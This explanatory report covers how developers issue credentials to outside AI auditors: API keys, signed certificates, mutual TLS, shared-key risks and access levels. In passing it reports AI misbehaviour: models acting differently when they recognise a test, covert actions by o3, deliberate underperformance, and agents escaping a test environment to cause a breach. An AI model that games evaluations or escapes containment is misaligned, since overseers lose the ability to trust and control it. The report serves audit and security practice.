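# Credentials for third-party auditors of AI systems: signed certificates and limited-scope tokens

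## What outside auditors need access to, and what a credential is

AI developers increasingly let outside organisations test their models and inspect their safety practices. In this report, an auditor is any person or organisation outside the developer that does this work. Auditors often need access to things the public cannot see, such as a model before its release, a version with weaker safeguards, or records of the developer's own tests. A credential is a secret or signed object that a computer system accepts as proof that an auditor is allowed this access. How the developer issues, limits and withdraws credentials affects how much an auditor can learn and how much damage a thief could do with a stolen one.

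Suppose a developer gives an auditor ten days with a pre-release model. The auditor needs to send the model several thousand prompts through its API (application programming interface, which lets software send requests and receive answers). The auditor also needs to read the reasoning text the model writes before it answers, and some internal documents, such as the developer's own test results. The documents are probably on a different system from the model. The developer must therefore decide how to grant access to each system, which of the auditor's staff may use it, and what happens to that access after the ten days.

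*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The paper argues that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or rerun failed tests. Slow paperwork makes this worse, since a credential that takes two days to arrange uses up a fifth of a ten-day window.

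### Who the auditors are

Few outside organisations audit AI systems. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes the main ones for a taskforce convened by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR measures, among other things, how well models carry out substantial general-purpose tasks, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Governments do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

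Outside auditors work with the companies that build the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long-running autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It gave testers early versions of the model, and gave some of them the model's reasoning text, because signs that a model is deliberately underperforming may appear only in that text. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

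Not all of these organisations would call themselves auditors. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, states that METR did not mean to claim it had audited anything. Its staff still face the same access problem as a firm that calls itself an auditor, and their access has grown. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received existing internal materials and written answers, and interviewed key employees. A year later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October 2026 six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Auditors who work this way need something close to an employee's login as well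 as a key to a model.

### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they call AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | What the auditor learns about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts; read answers and reasoning text; use versions without safety training; switch safety filters off | The developer's standing instructions to the model, broad facts about its training data, a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
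| AL2 (grey-box) | Train the model further on the auditor's own data; change how it picks words; see the probability of each word | Settings used in deployment, detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Inspect and change the model's internal states; train it towards a goal of the auditor's choosing; test the safety filters separately | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

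At AL1, an auditor can tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to. If the released version refuses to help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, the auditor learns little about what the model knows, but can find out by making the same request to a version without safety training.

AL2 helps with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). If the API returns the probability of each word in a text that the auditor supplies, the auditor can calculate the chance of that exact answer without having to sample it. Further training on the auditor's own data can also draw out abilities that safety training has hidden.

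At AL3 the auditor can look for things the model never writes down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Claude Mythos Preview for signs that the model recognised a test. Unspoken recognition appeared at a rate of 6.5 per cent, against 0.8 per cent for recognition stated in the reasoning text. An auditor with only the text would have seen the smaller figure. This matters because models can behave better when they believe they are being tested. When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed the reasoning about being in a test from OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. That experiment required editing the reasoning text, which is a different permission from reading it.

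Anthropic carried out the Mythos analysis itself. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access to a closed model, so the case for AL3 rests mostly on developers' internal work and on studies of open models. Deeper access is also not always what an auditor lacks. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits while varying the auditor's access to model internals, number of queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a small classifier treated two groups of people, but access was decisive for catching a developer passing off a false response as the model's own. Two of the three tasks used small, purpose-built classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to the largest models. Still, the result suggests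 that capping the number of queries can restrict an audit as much as denying access to model internals, and a developer can set both limits through the credential.

The meaning of these labels varies between papers. Hurel and colleagues adopt AL1 to AL3 in their own framework but place raw reasoning text and the model's standing instructions at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues place both at AL1. An auditor whose contract promises "AL1 access" might therefore find that it excludes the reasoning text. A credential that lists each permitted action avoids this ambiguity.

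### The model and the machines around it

A credential may grant access to the developer's model or to the infrastructure that runs the tests. The consequences of losing these two kinds of credential differ, although people often call both "access".

A credential for the model lets the holder send prompts, receive answers, and do whatever else the access level allows. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can stay on the developer's servers. A credential for the evaluation environment (the isolated computers on which the auditor tests the model) may let the holder start and stop machines, change the test code, and read transcripts of everything the model has produced. The environment may belong to the auditor or to the developer.

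Hurel and colleagues keep these apart in their list of access types. The list has entries for model outputs, model internals, configuration and training data, as well as for the surrounding tools and network connections, and for the servers themselves. The entry for the surrounding tools includes API credentials because test software needs them to call the model, and developers and auditors commonly store a key where the software can find it. Someone who breaks into the environment may therefore also get the key to the model. The reverse is less likely, since permission to send prompts does not ordinarily let anyone log in to the machines that send them.

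METR (2026) reports two attacks in 2026, one of each sort. In March, attackers stole one of its API keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its publicly reachable systems and tried unsuccessfully to access internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information and describes both as near-misses.

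### Authentication, authorisation and the API key

When a server receives a request, it must establish who sent it, which is called authentication, and decide what the sender may do, which is called authorisation. If a request for the developer's internal test results arrives on day three of the ten-day engagement, the server must confirm that the request comes from the auditor and that the engagement covers this document. A failure of authentication lets a stranger in, while a failure of authorisation lets the auditor, or anyone who has taken over the auditor's account, open files unrelated to the audit.

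The most common credential for AI models is the API key, a long random string that the provider creates and links to an account. The auditor's software attaches the string to every request. The server looks it up and, if it finds a match, treats the request as coming from that account. API keys are popular because they are cheap and easy to set up.

The key is weak authentication, however, because the server can verify only that the sender has a copy of the string. It cannot distinguish the auditor from a former employee, a subcontractor or a thief, and if five colleagues share a key, the server's records attribute all their work to one account. Programs also send the key with every request and store it in their files, so it can leak from many places. METR's stolen key worked for the attackers because the server could not detect that someone else was using it.

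Ordinary keys also handle authorisation poorly. A key typically carries the permissions of the whole account and usually works until someone deletes it. It does not record which models the auditor may use, or that the engagement ends after ten days. Some providers let customers restrict individual keys, which limits the damage but does not stop a copied key from working. The March theft involved public models, so the attackers gained little beyond free use. Theft of a key to a pre-release model with reduced safeguards would have been considerably more serious.

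Public-key cryptography lets an auditor authenticate without handing over a secret. The auditor's computer generates two mathematically linked numbers. The auditor keeps one, the private key, and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. The auditor can use the private key to compute a number, called a digital signature, from a particular message. Anyone with the public key can use it to check that the signature matches the message, but not to produce new signatures.

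RSA, one of the oldest such schemes, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, whose product is 33, the public key is the pair (33, 3), and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the auditor raises it to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the server raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message, so the signature is valid. If anyone had changed the message to 5, the two would not match. An attacker could factor 33 and work out the private key in seconds, so real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. The signer also first condenses the message into a short fingerprint and pads it in a fixed format.

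To log in this way, the auditor requests access and the server replies with a new random number. The auditor's software signs that number with the private key, and the server checks the signature against the public key on file. The private key never leaves the auditor's machine, and an eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded signature because the server picks a different number each time. The server must have the correct public key for each auditor, which is the problem that certificates address. A valid signature establishes only who the auditor is, so the developer must still specify what that auditor may do.

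That decision usually follows the principle of least privilege, under which a credential permits only what its holder's task requires. Hurel and colleagues recommend it for outside evaluators, as do Charnock and colleagues, who also recommend temporary accounts that disable themselves. In the ten-day case, the credential would let the auditor prompt one model, see its reasoning text, and read a named set of documents. It would not let the auditor train the model further, and it would expire after ten days.

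This principle is in some tension with what auditors say they need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to give embedded evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees. Auditors also cannot always predict what they will want to see, since a strange result partway through an audit may call for a document that nobody listed at the start. The two positions are compatible if "least" means the least access the task requires and the task is broad. But a developer could also use the principle to justify withholding access that an audit needs, and a narrow credential serves the auditor badly unless there is a quick way to widen it.

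### Access terms in late 2026

Developers still settle these matters case by case. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who share non-public information typically do so through bespoke contracts whose terms are rarely public. The publicly known arrangements vary widely. METR's staff work inside Anthropic with employee-like access. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and caused a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, those researchers had seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. In September 2026, OpenAI published its own list of four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

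In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving third parties access to frontier models, and described access decisions as "ad hoc". None appears to have emerged since. The nearest candidate is AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum letter of September 2026 cites its early adoption by METR, SecureBio and the research group Transluce, but still calls for access conditions to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access" to assess the system in question, but doesn't specify what kind of credential should provide it. Later in September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the companies' promises of employee-like access but warned that their impact would depend heavily on implementation. On 25 November, Goyal and colleagues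 called the wider question of auditors' authority unresolved. For now, an auditor that works with several developers has to expect different credentials and rules from each.

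## Shared credentials and what goes wrong with them

A shared credential is a single secret that several people, organisations, projects or programs use, so the server treats them all as one account. Two auditors with separate keys do not share a credential, even if their permissions are identical, because the server can tell their requests apart and the developer can cancel one key without affecting the other. People also share passwords and logged-in sessions, but API keys are especially easy to share because anyone can paste one into a message.

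### Four kinds of sharing

A team at one auditor often shares a key. Suppose five people work on the ten-day engagement described earlier, and on day six the developer notices that someone has used the key to download an internal report unrelated to the audit. The server's records do not show which of them did it, so all five must explain what they did, and the developer may suspend the key in the meantime. If one of them resigns, that person still has a copy of the key, and the only way to shut them out is to cancel it. The other four then have to stop their tests until they have installed a new one, so they may be tempted to leave the old key working.

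If several organisations share a key, cancelling it interrupts all their audits at once. They also share a rate limit, the cap developers usually set on how many requests an account can make in a given period. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that researchers often get a single rate-limited endpoint (the web address that receives their requests) and share it with other testers. They quickly reach the cap and cannot finish large evaluations before the model's release. Even if these testers have separate keys, one tester's heavy use slows the others down because they share a limit.

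Sharing a request limit can delay a test by days. Suppose an endpoint accepts 40,000 requests a day, and an auditor is looking for a dangerous answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts. The auditor needs about 30,000 answers to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 per cent (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05). With sole use of the endpoint, the auditor could collect them in under a day, but if four auditors split the limit evenly, the same test takes three days of a ten-day window.

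Separate limits would guarantee each auditor 10,000 requests a day, but the total would still be 40,000, and any requests one auditor didn't use would be wasted. The developer could instead guarantee each auditor a minimum and let the busy ones use whatever is left over. This requires separate credentials, so that the developer can tell which auditor sent each request.

Auditors may not be able to insist on this. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing windows and limited API access to this dependence.

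An auditor may also use one key for several projects, which makes a leak harder to contain. For example, the auditor might use the same key to run a routine benchmark on a public model and to test a pre-release model with weaker safeguards. Staff will probably guard the benchmark code less carefully than the pre-release tests, and might publish it with the key still inside. Anyone who finds the key can use the pre-release model. A shared key also stays valid for too long. When the pre-release project ends, nobody cancels the key because the auditor still needs it for the benchmark.

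Finally, a person may share a credential with their own software, for example by pasting their login into a test script. The script then has all the person's permissions, including access to documents it doesn't need. If the account downloads 400 documents at three in the morning, the developer cannot tell from the records whether the person was working late, the script malfunctioned or a thief had copied the login. Some protections designed for people also stop working. A script cannot read a code from someone's phone, so the team may switch that check off for the whole account. The risk is greater if the software runs an AI model that can find the login and use it on its own.

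### How the number of holders affects the risk

Suppose 20 people hold the same key, and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, perhaps by publishing it in code or typing it into a fake login page. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. With 5 holders it would be about 10 per cent, and with 50 holders about 64 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is an assumption, but the risk rises quickly with the number of holders even when each is fairly careful.

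Giving all 20 people their own keys reduces how much a leak exposes, but the chance of a leak in a year is still 33 per cent because there are now 20 keys to lose. Suppose each person works on a different part of the audit. A leak of the shared key exposes all 20 parts, so the expected number of parts exposed in a year is 0.33 × 20, or about 6.6. With individual keys that each open one part, the expected number is 20 × 0.02, or 0.4.

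This reduction depends on the keys having different permissions. If all 20 people can query the same pre-release model, a thief needs only one of their keys to reach it, so individual keys do not reduce the exposure. The developer can still see whose key the thief used and cancel it while the other 19 people keep working.

The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent, but if 20 colleagues store their individual keys in the same folder, one break-in can expose them all. It probably understates the risk of a shared key, because it assumes that each holder is as likely to leak a shared key as an individual one. In practice, every time someone sends a shared key to a new colleague, another copy stays behind in an email or chat. Over a ten-day engagement, the same assumptions give only about a 1 per cent chance of a leak among 20 people, provided that the key expires at the end.

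### The Mythos Preview access

In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used a contractor's evaluation access to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and withheld it from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic gave it to 11 named partners and around 40 other organisations for defensive security work under its Project Glasswing programme.

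Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. An unnamed person familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg the account and supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes at length from the Bloomberg report on how the group got in. One member had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through a company they had done contract work for. The group then guessed the new model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. A data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, had revealed details of that format. The source said that the group avoided cybersecurity prompts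 so that Anthropic would not notice, and instead tried tasks such as building simple websites. The source also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic added that it had no indication that the activity extended beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not confirm the guessed location or the claim about other models.

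VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the company had cut off the group's access, or whether the group had used the model's offensive abilities. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation since.

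If Bloomberg's account is right, at least one control failed, and probably two. First, people whom Anthropic had not approved used the access of someone it had approved. Issuing one credential per person does not prevent this, because the holder can still share a key or a logged-in session. Second, the credential seems to have worked for a model whose location its holder had to guess. A server that checked each request against a list of models permitted to that person would have refused the request even if the guess was correct. Anthropic may have approved the contractor for Mythos, in which case only the first control failed.

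The Next Web attributes the incident to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of the vendor. That gap may explain how outsiders came to use a contractor's access, but not why the access covered Mythos, since the developer ordinarily decides which models an account can use. If each of the contractor's staff had an individual credential, Anthropic could at least have looked up whose was used to access Mythos and cancelled it. Cancelling a key shared by all the staff would have stopped their legitimate work too. It is not public whether the contractor used individual or shared credentials.

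David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies had probably been able to use Mythos, and that a leak "was bound to happen". The number is Lindner's guess, but the earlier arithmetic supports his conclusion. If there are 1,000 holders and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 86 per cent. In June, Anthropic extended access to 150 more organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). That makes another leak more likely, unless the new holders are far more careful than the old ones.

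### How experts rate the risks

Hurel and colleagues tried to rate the security risks of each kind of outside access. They consulted 39 experts, partly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. The participants included evaluators, AI engineers, cybersecurity specialists and policy experts, some of them from AI developers. Google supported the project. Outsiders test Google's models, so it has an interest in how the risks of access are described, although the recommendations assign every technical control to developers. The study covers only closed models, whose weights are not public.

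Two of its risks concern credentials directly. In credential compromise, an attacker obtains an outside party's credentials, for example through phishing, a break-in or an insider. In access persistence, access remains active after the authorised period and an attacker exploits it. The study rates both for eight types of access:

| Type of access | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|
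| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High |
| Configuration, such as standing instructions | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Medium | Not applicable |
| Evaluation data and results | Medium | Not applicable |
| Surrounding tools and network connections | Not applicable | High |
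| Servers that run the model | High | High |

The ratings measure how much a type of access helps an attacker, not how likely an incident is. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that the attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that the access meaningfully helps the attacker but is not the main mechanism. The medium rating for prompts is therefore little evidence of how often auditors lose their keys. In that entry, Hurel and colleagues mention evaluators' credentials that people leak, fail to safeguard or share inadequately, which is the matrix's only direct reference to sharing. Servers get the highest rating for both risks, partly because access to them is the hardest to detect and revoke.

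These are expert judgements, which the authors describe as "indicative rather than conclusive", and they are not fully consistent. An earlier table in the same study, which lists the risks of each type of access, includes credential compromise for only two types, the servers and the surrounding tools. The matrix marks it as not applicable to the tools, and rates it medium for six types where the earlier table left it out. According to the accompanying text, credential compromise and access persistence amplify threats across every type of access, which is a broader claim than either table supports. The text is more plausible than the "not applicable" entry, since test software commonly holds the key that a thief would want.

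The entries for access persistence raise a similar doubt, because the matrix marks this risk as not applicable to someone who can read the model's internals. But if an auditor's account stays open after an engagement, a thief could use it months later to copy the model's weights or those of a newer version.

Few of the study's examples involve auditors. Its example of credential compromise is an August 2025 incident in which attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot that Salesloft supplied to users of Salesforce, a customer-records service. They used the tokens to copy large volumes of customer data, and looked in particular for further credentials, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud service. This shows how one stolen credential can lead to others, but the victims were ordinary businesses. The example of access persistence is weaker. A contractor for Anthropic had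 left a folder of guidance on fine-tuning open to anyone, which is a different mistake from failing to close an account.

Among accidental exposures, the leak of Meta's LLaMA model is the closest example to an audit. In February 2023, Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and someone published all of it, including the weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could not retrieve the weights from people who had downloaded them, but a developer that gives auditors only a key can cancel that key if it leaks.

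Hurel and colleagues also recommend controls for each risk. They make developers responsible for the technical controls below, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for the rest.

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedural controls | Contractual controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential compromise | Multifactor authentication; hardware security keys; least privilege | Security training; monitoring for unusual activity; a security standard for third-party access | Duty to report breaches; joint security standards; mandatory assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins |
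| Access persistence | Automatic expiry of credentials | Regular checks on who has access; termination checklists; procedures for people who leave | Time limits on access; termination procedures; identification of dormant accounts |

Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A hardware security key is a small device that stores a private key and signs login requests. The study recommends further controls for other risks, including API endpoints tailored to the evaluation task, logs of each session, and a time limit on attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. Some of these also restrict what a credential can do.

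Several of the controls on the list work poorly when people share a credential, though the list has no rule that each person should have their own. Five people in different cities cannot all carry the same hardware key. Monitoring for unusual activity also becomes harder, because a midnight login from another country stands out if the account's only user normally logs in from London during office hours, but looks normal if five people in three time zones share the account. A shared account also never appears dormant while anyone is still using it, even if the other four left months ago.

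### When sharing might be worth it

Small teams can reasonably reply that sharing a key is cheaper and faster. Suppose five people work on a ten-day audit, each key takes ten minutes to set up, and the developer needs two days to replace a leaked one. If each person again has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a leak, the chance of any leak during the audit is about 0.3 per cent. If a shared key leaked, all five people would lose two days, or ten working days in total. The expected loss is therefore about 13 minutes, or 23 with setup included. Individual keys take 50 minutes to set up and have an expected loss of about 3 minutes, for a total of 53. Judged only by staff time, sharing saves the team half an hour.

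This leaves out what a thief could do with the key. For a public model with a low spending cap, the thief gains little, and a small team may value half an hour more than the extra protection. For a pre-release model with reduced safeguards, cancelling the key quickly matters a great deal. If only one person uses the key, the developer can suspend it at the first sign of trouble and lose little if the alarm is false. Suspending a shared key stops the whole audit, so the developer has a reason to wait for better evidence while the thief keeps using it.

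Auditors are most tempted to share a key when the developer is slow to approve new users. If each approval takes two days, a team with a ten-day window may pass one key around even if the contract forbids it. The developer can remove much of that temptation by approving the team once and letting a named person at the auditor create keys for colleagues, all under one usage limit. Setup time stays at about ten minutes a person, and the developer can still cancel each key separately.

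Auditors may also prefer shared keys for privacy. Individual keys give the developer a detailed record of which staff member tested what, and an auditor that depends on the developer's goodwill may not want its staff watched so closely. The auditor can address this by labeling keys with numbers instead of names and keeping the list of names itself. The developer can then cancel a key immediately, and ask the auditor who holds it only if there is something to investigate.

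## Signed certificates: proving who the auditor is

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person, organisation or machine. It lets the developer's server reliably get the right public key for each auditor. A developer could collect the keys by hand instead, which is easy for one team of five. But if ten auditors with 20 staff each work with four developers, the 200 keys have to be registered correctly with each developer, which takes 800 registrations, and a key has to be registered again with all four whenever its owner replaces a laptop. With certificates, each developer needs only the public key of an issuer it trusts. The issuer signs one certificate for each of the 200 people, and all four developers can check its signature.

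### What a certificate contains

Most certificates use the X.509 format, which dates from 1988. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) defines how internet software should use it. The table shows the main fields, filled in for Anna Novak, who works for a fictional auditor, Example Audits, and is about to start a ten-day engagement.

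| Field | What it holds | Anna's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | A number that the issuer uses only once | 4821 |
| Issuer | The organisation that signed the certificate | The developer's certificate office |
| Subject | The holder of the matching private key | Anna Novak, Example Audits |
| Public key | The subject's public key and its type | A 3,072-bit RSA key |
| Validity | The first and last moments at which the certificate counts | 1 March, 09:00, to 10 March, 18:00 |
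| Permitted uses | The cryptographic jobs the key may do | Identifying its holder to a server |
| Signature | The issuer's signature over everything above | A long number |

The "permitted uses" field can specify that a key is for logging in, signing documents, or signing other certificates, but it does not usually list models or files.

The certificate contains nothing secret, and if anyone changes a name or a date, the issuer's signature no longer matches. Anna can therefore send her certificate by ordinary email, and the developer can store it on an unprotected machine. Handling an API key this way would be unsafe because anyone who copied it could use it.

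### How an auditor gets a certificate

Anna's computer first generates a key pair, ideally on a hardware security key that never releases the private key. Her software puts her name and public key into a certificate signing request and signs the request with the private key. The signature shows the issuer that the sender holds the matching private key.

Cooper and colleagues also allow the issuer to take the subject's word that she holds the private key, or to have her present the key. Both are worse. An issuer that has seen Anna's private key can impersonate her. An issuer that takes her word might give her a certificate that pairs her name with a colleague's public key. She could not log in with it without the matching private key, but she could claim the colleague's signed reports as her own.

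The issuer must then establish that the person asking is Anna Novak and that she works for Example Audits. It might look at her passport on a video call and call Example Audits on a number it already has. Under Cooper and colleagues' scheme, an issuer can delegate some of this work to a separate registration authority, so Example Audits' personnel department could check identities while the developer signs the certificates. Cryptography does not help with these checks. If an impostor fools the checker, the certificate will pass every later test that a genuine one would.

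If the checks succeed, the issuer sets the dates and permitted uses, signs the certificate and sends it back. The developer adds the issuer's public key to the list that its server trusts.

One issuer can also authorise another. For example, the developer could sign a certificate that lets Example Audits issue certificates to its own staff. The server would check Anna's certificate with Example Audits' public key, and check Example Audits' certificate with the developer's public key. Cooper and colleagues describe a "name constraints" field that limits whom an authorised issuer can certify, so the developer could restrict Example Audits to email addresses at its own domain. If Example Audits signed a certificate for someone at METR, the server would reject it. This suits a developer that wants to approve a team once and let a named person at the auditor add colleagues.

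### Mutual TLS

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts connections to secure websites. Usually only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides present one, and each proves that it holds the matching private key. In the current version of the protocol, the exchange goes roughly as follows:

1. Anna's computer sends the server a new random number and its half of the material for a one-off encryption key.
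2. The server replies with its own random number and its half of the material. Both sides can now calculate the encryption key, and they encrypt everything that follows.
3. The server asks for Anna's certificate and sends its own. It also condenses the conversation so far into a short fingerprint and signs that with its private key.
4. Anna's computer checks the server's certificate and signature. It then sends her certificate, and signs a fingerprint of the conversation, which by now includes the server's certificate.
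5. The server checks that a trusted issuer signed Anna's certificate, that the certificate is in date and allows this use, and that the public key in it fits her signature.

As in the simpler login described earlier, neither private key leaves its owner's machine, and an eavesdropper cannot reuse a recorded signature.

The method also defeats a common kind of phishing. Suppose an attacker lures Anna to a copy of the developer's site and passes her messages on to the real server. Her signature covers a conversation containing the fake site's certificate, so it does not match the conversation the real server had, and the server refuses the connection. If she had sent an API key to the fake site instead, the attacker could have used it immediately. The server's certificate also lets Anna's software confirm that it has reached the developer, but not which model is answering.

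Mutual TLS is harder to run than a system of API keys. Large services often place a separate machine in front of their servers to decrypt and distribute incoming requests. Anna's TLS connection ends at that machine, which must then pass her identity to the servers behind it. If the servers accept any message that carries her name, an attacker who can reach them directly can impersonate her without her certificate.

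*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) standardises mutual TLS as a way for software to identify itself to a server that issues tokens, and to tie a token to a certificate. It accepts both certificates from an issuer and self-signed ones, which the holder signs with their own private key. A self-signed certificate carries no outside evidence of identity, so the developer has to register each one. For five people over ten days, that may be less work than setting up an issuer.

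### Identity, accreditation and audit reports

"Certificate" can also mean a document stating that an organisation is competent to carry out audits, or sometimes the signed report at the end of an audit. A certificate of identity does not imply that the auditor is competent or that an audit has been completed.

Suppose four people register a company called Frontier Assurance on Monday. On Tuesday an issuer checks the company register and the director's passport, then signs a certificate in the company's name. The certificate is genuine, so a server that admits anyone with a valid certificate would let the company in, even though it has no trained staff and has never tested a model.

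A year later, an accreditation body examines the company's methods and staff and accredits it as an auditor. Accreditation is some evidence of competence, but it does not show that Frontier Assurance has audited any particular model. If the company then publishes a signed report on a model, readers can verify that the company signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not show whether the tests took place or the conclusions are sound. The company could also have signed the report without accreditation, since anyone with a key pair can sign a file.

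An issuer could include accreditation as an extra field in the identity certificate, which conveniently gives the server both facts at once. But accreditation can lapse or change while the holder's identity stays the same. If 20 employees have certificates that list the auditor's accreditation, the issuer has to replace all 20 when the accreditation changes. Cooper and colleagues anticipate separate "attribute certificates" for such facts, and suggest that it may then be appropriate to put fewer of them in the identity certificate. Separate certificates also let the body that assessed the auditor certify its competence while someone else certifies its identity.

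### Certificates for people, organisations and machines

A certificate in Anna's name lets the developer trace each connection to her key, while one that names only Example Audits lets the developer trace it only to the organisation's key. If five colleagues copy the organisation's private key to their laptops, it has all the problems of a shared API key. An organisation's certificate is better suited to signing reports or its staff's certificates, because the private key can then stay in one well-guarded place.

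Test software also needs its own identity. An auditor might run a benchmark on 200 computers rented for an afternoon, and these can't be identified by passport as a person can. If the software uses Anna's certificate, the developer cannot tell its activity from hers.

SPIFFE is an open standard for giving software its own identity. Each program's name combines a trust domain, such as the auditor's, with a path within it, such as "benchmark-runner". The program proves its name with an identity document, which is valid if an authority in the same trust domain has signed it. SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* requires that others can check both that the document is authentic and that it belongs to whoever presents it. For the second check, the program must prove that it holds the private key, because certificates are public and anyone can present one.

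The identity document can be an ordinary X.509 certificate or a signed token. SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can use it to impersonate the program. It notes that a token may be the only option when a machine in the middle decrypts the traffic, as in the arrangement that complicates mutual TLS.

With SPIFFE, a program also requests its credential from a service on its own machine. In common implementations, that service checks the program from outside, for example by looking at which user account started it or which packaged software image it came from, and then supplies a short-lived certificate and private key. The auditor's staff therefore don't have to paste a long-lived secret into the test code, where it might later be published. But the arrangement is only as reliable as those checks. If the service identifies programs by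 user account alone, any other program under that account can get the same certificate.

To accept these certificates, a developer must also trust the authority in the auditor's trust domain that signs them. Human and machine certificates therefore raise the same question of who should issue them.

### Who should issue the certificates

Each developer could issue certificates to its own auditors, or the auditor's organisation could certify its own staff. An accreditation body or a government could also issue certificates to all auditors. The table compares whom the other parties have to trust in each case, and what an attacker could do with the issuer's signing key.

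| Issuer | What the others must trust | If an attacker takes over the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer | Auditors trust the developer to issue promptly and not to create extra certificates in their names | The attacker can pose as any auditor, but only at that developer |
| The auditor's organisation | Developers trust the auditor to check its staff and guard its signing key | The attacker can pose as that auditor's staff at every developer that accepts its certificates |
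| An accreditation body | Developers and auditors trust the body's identity checks and its security | The attacker can pose as any auditor at every developer |
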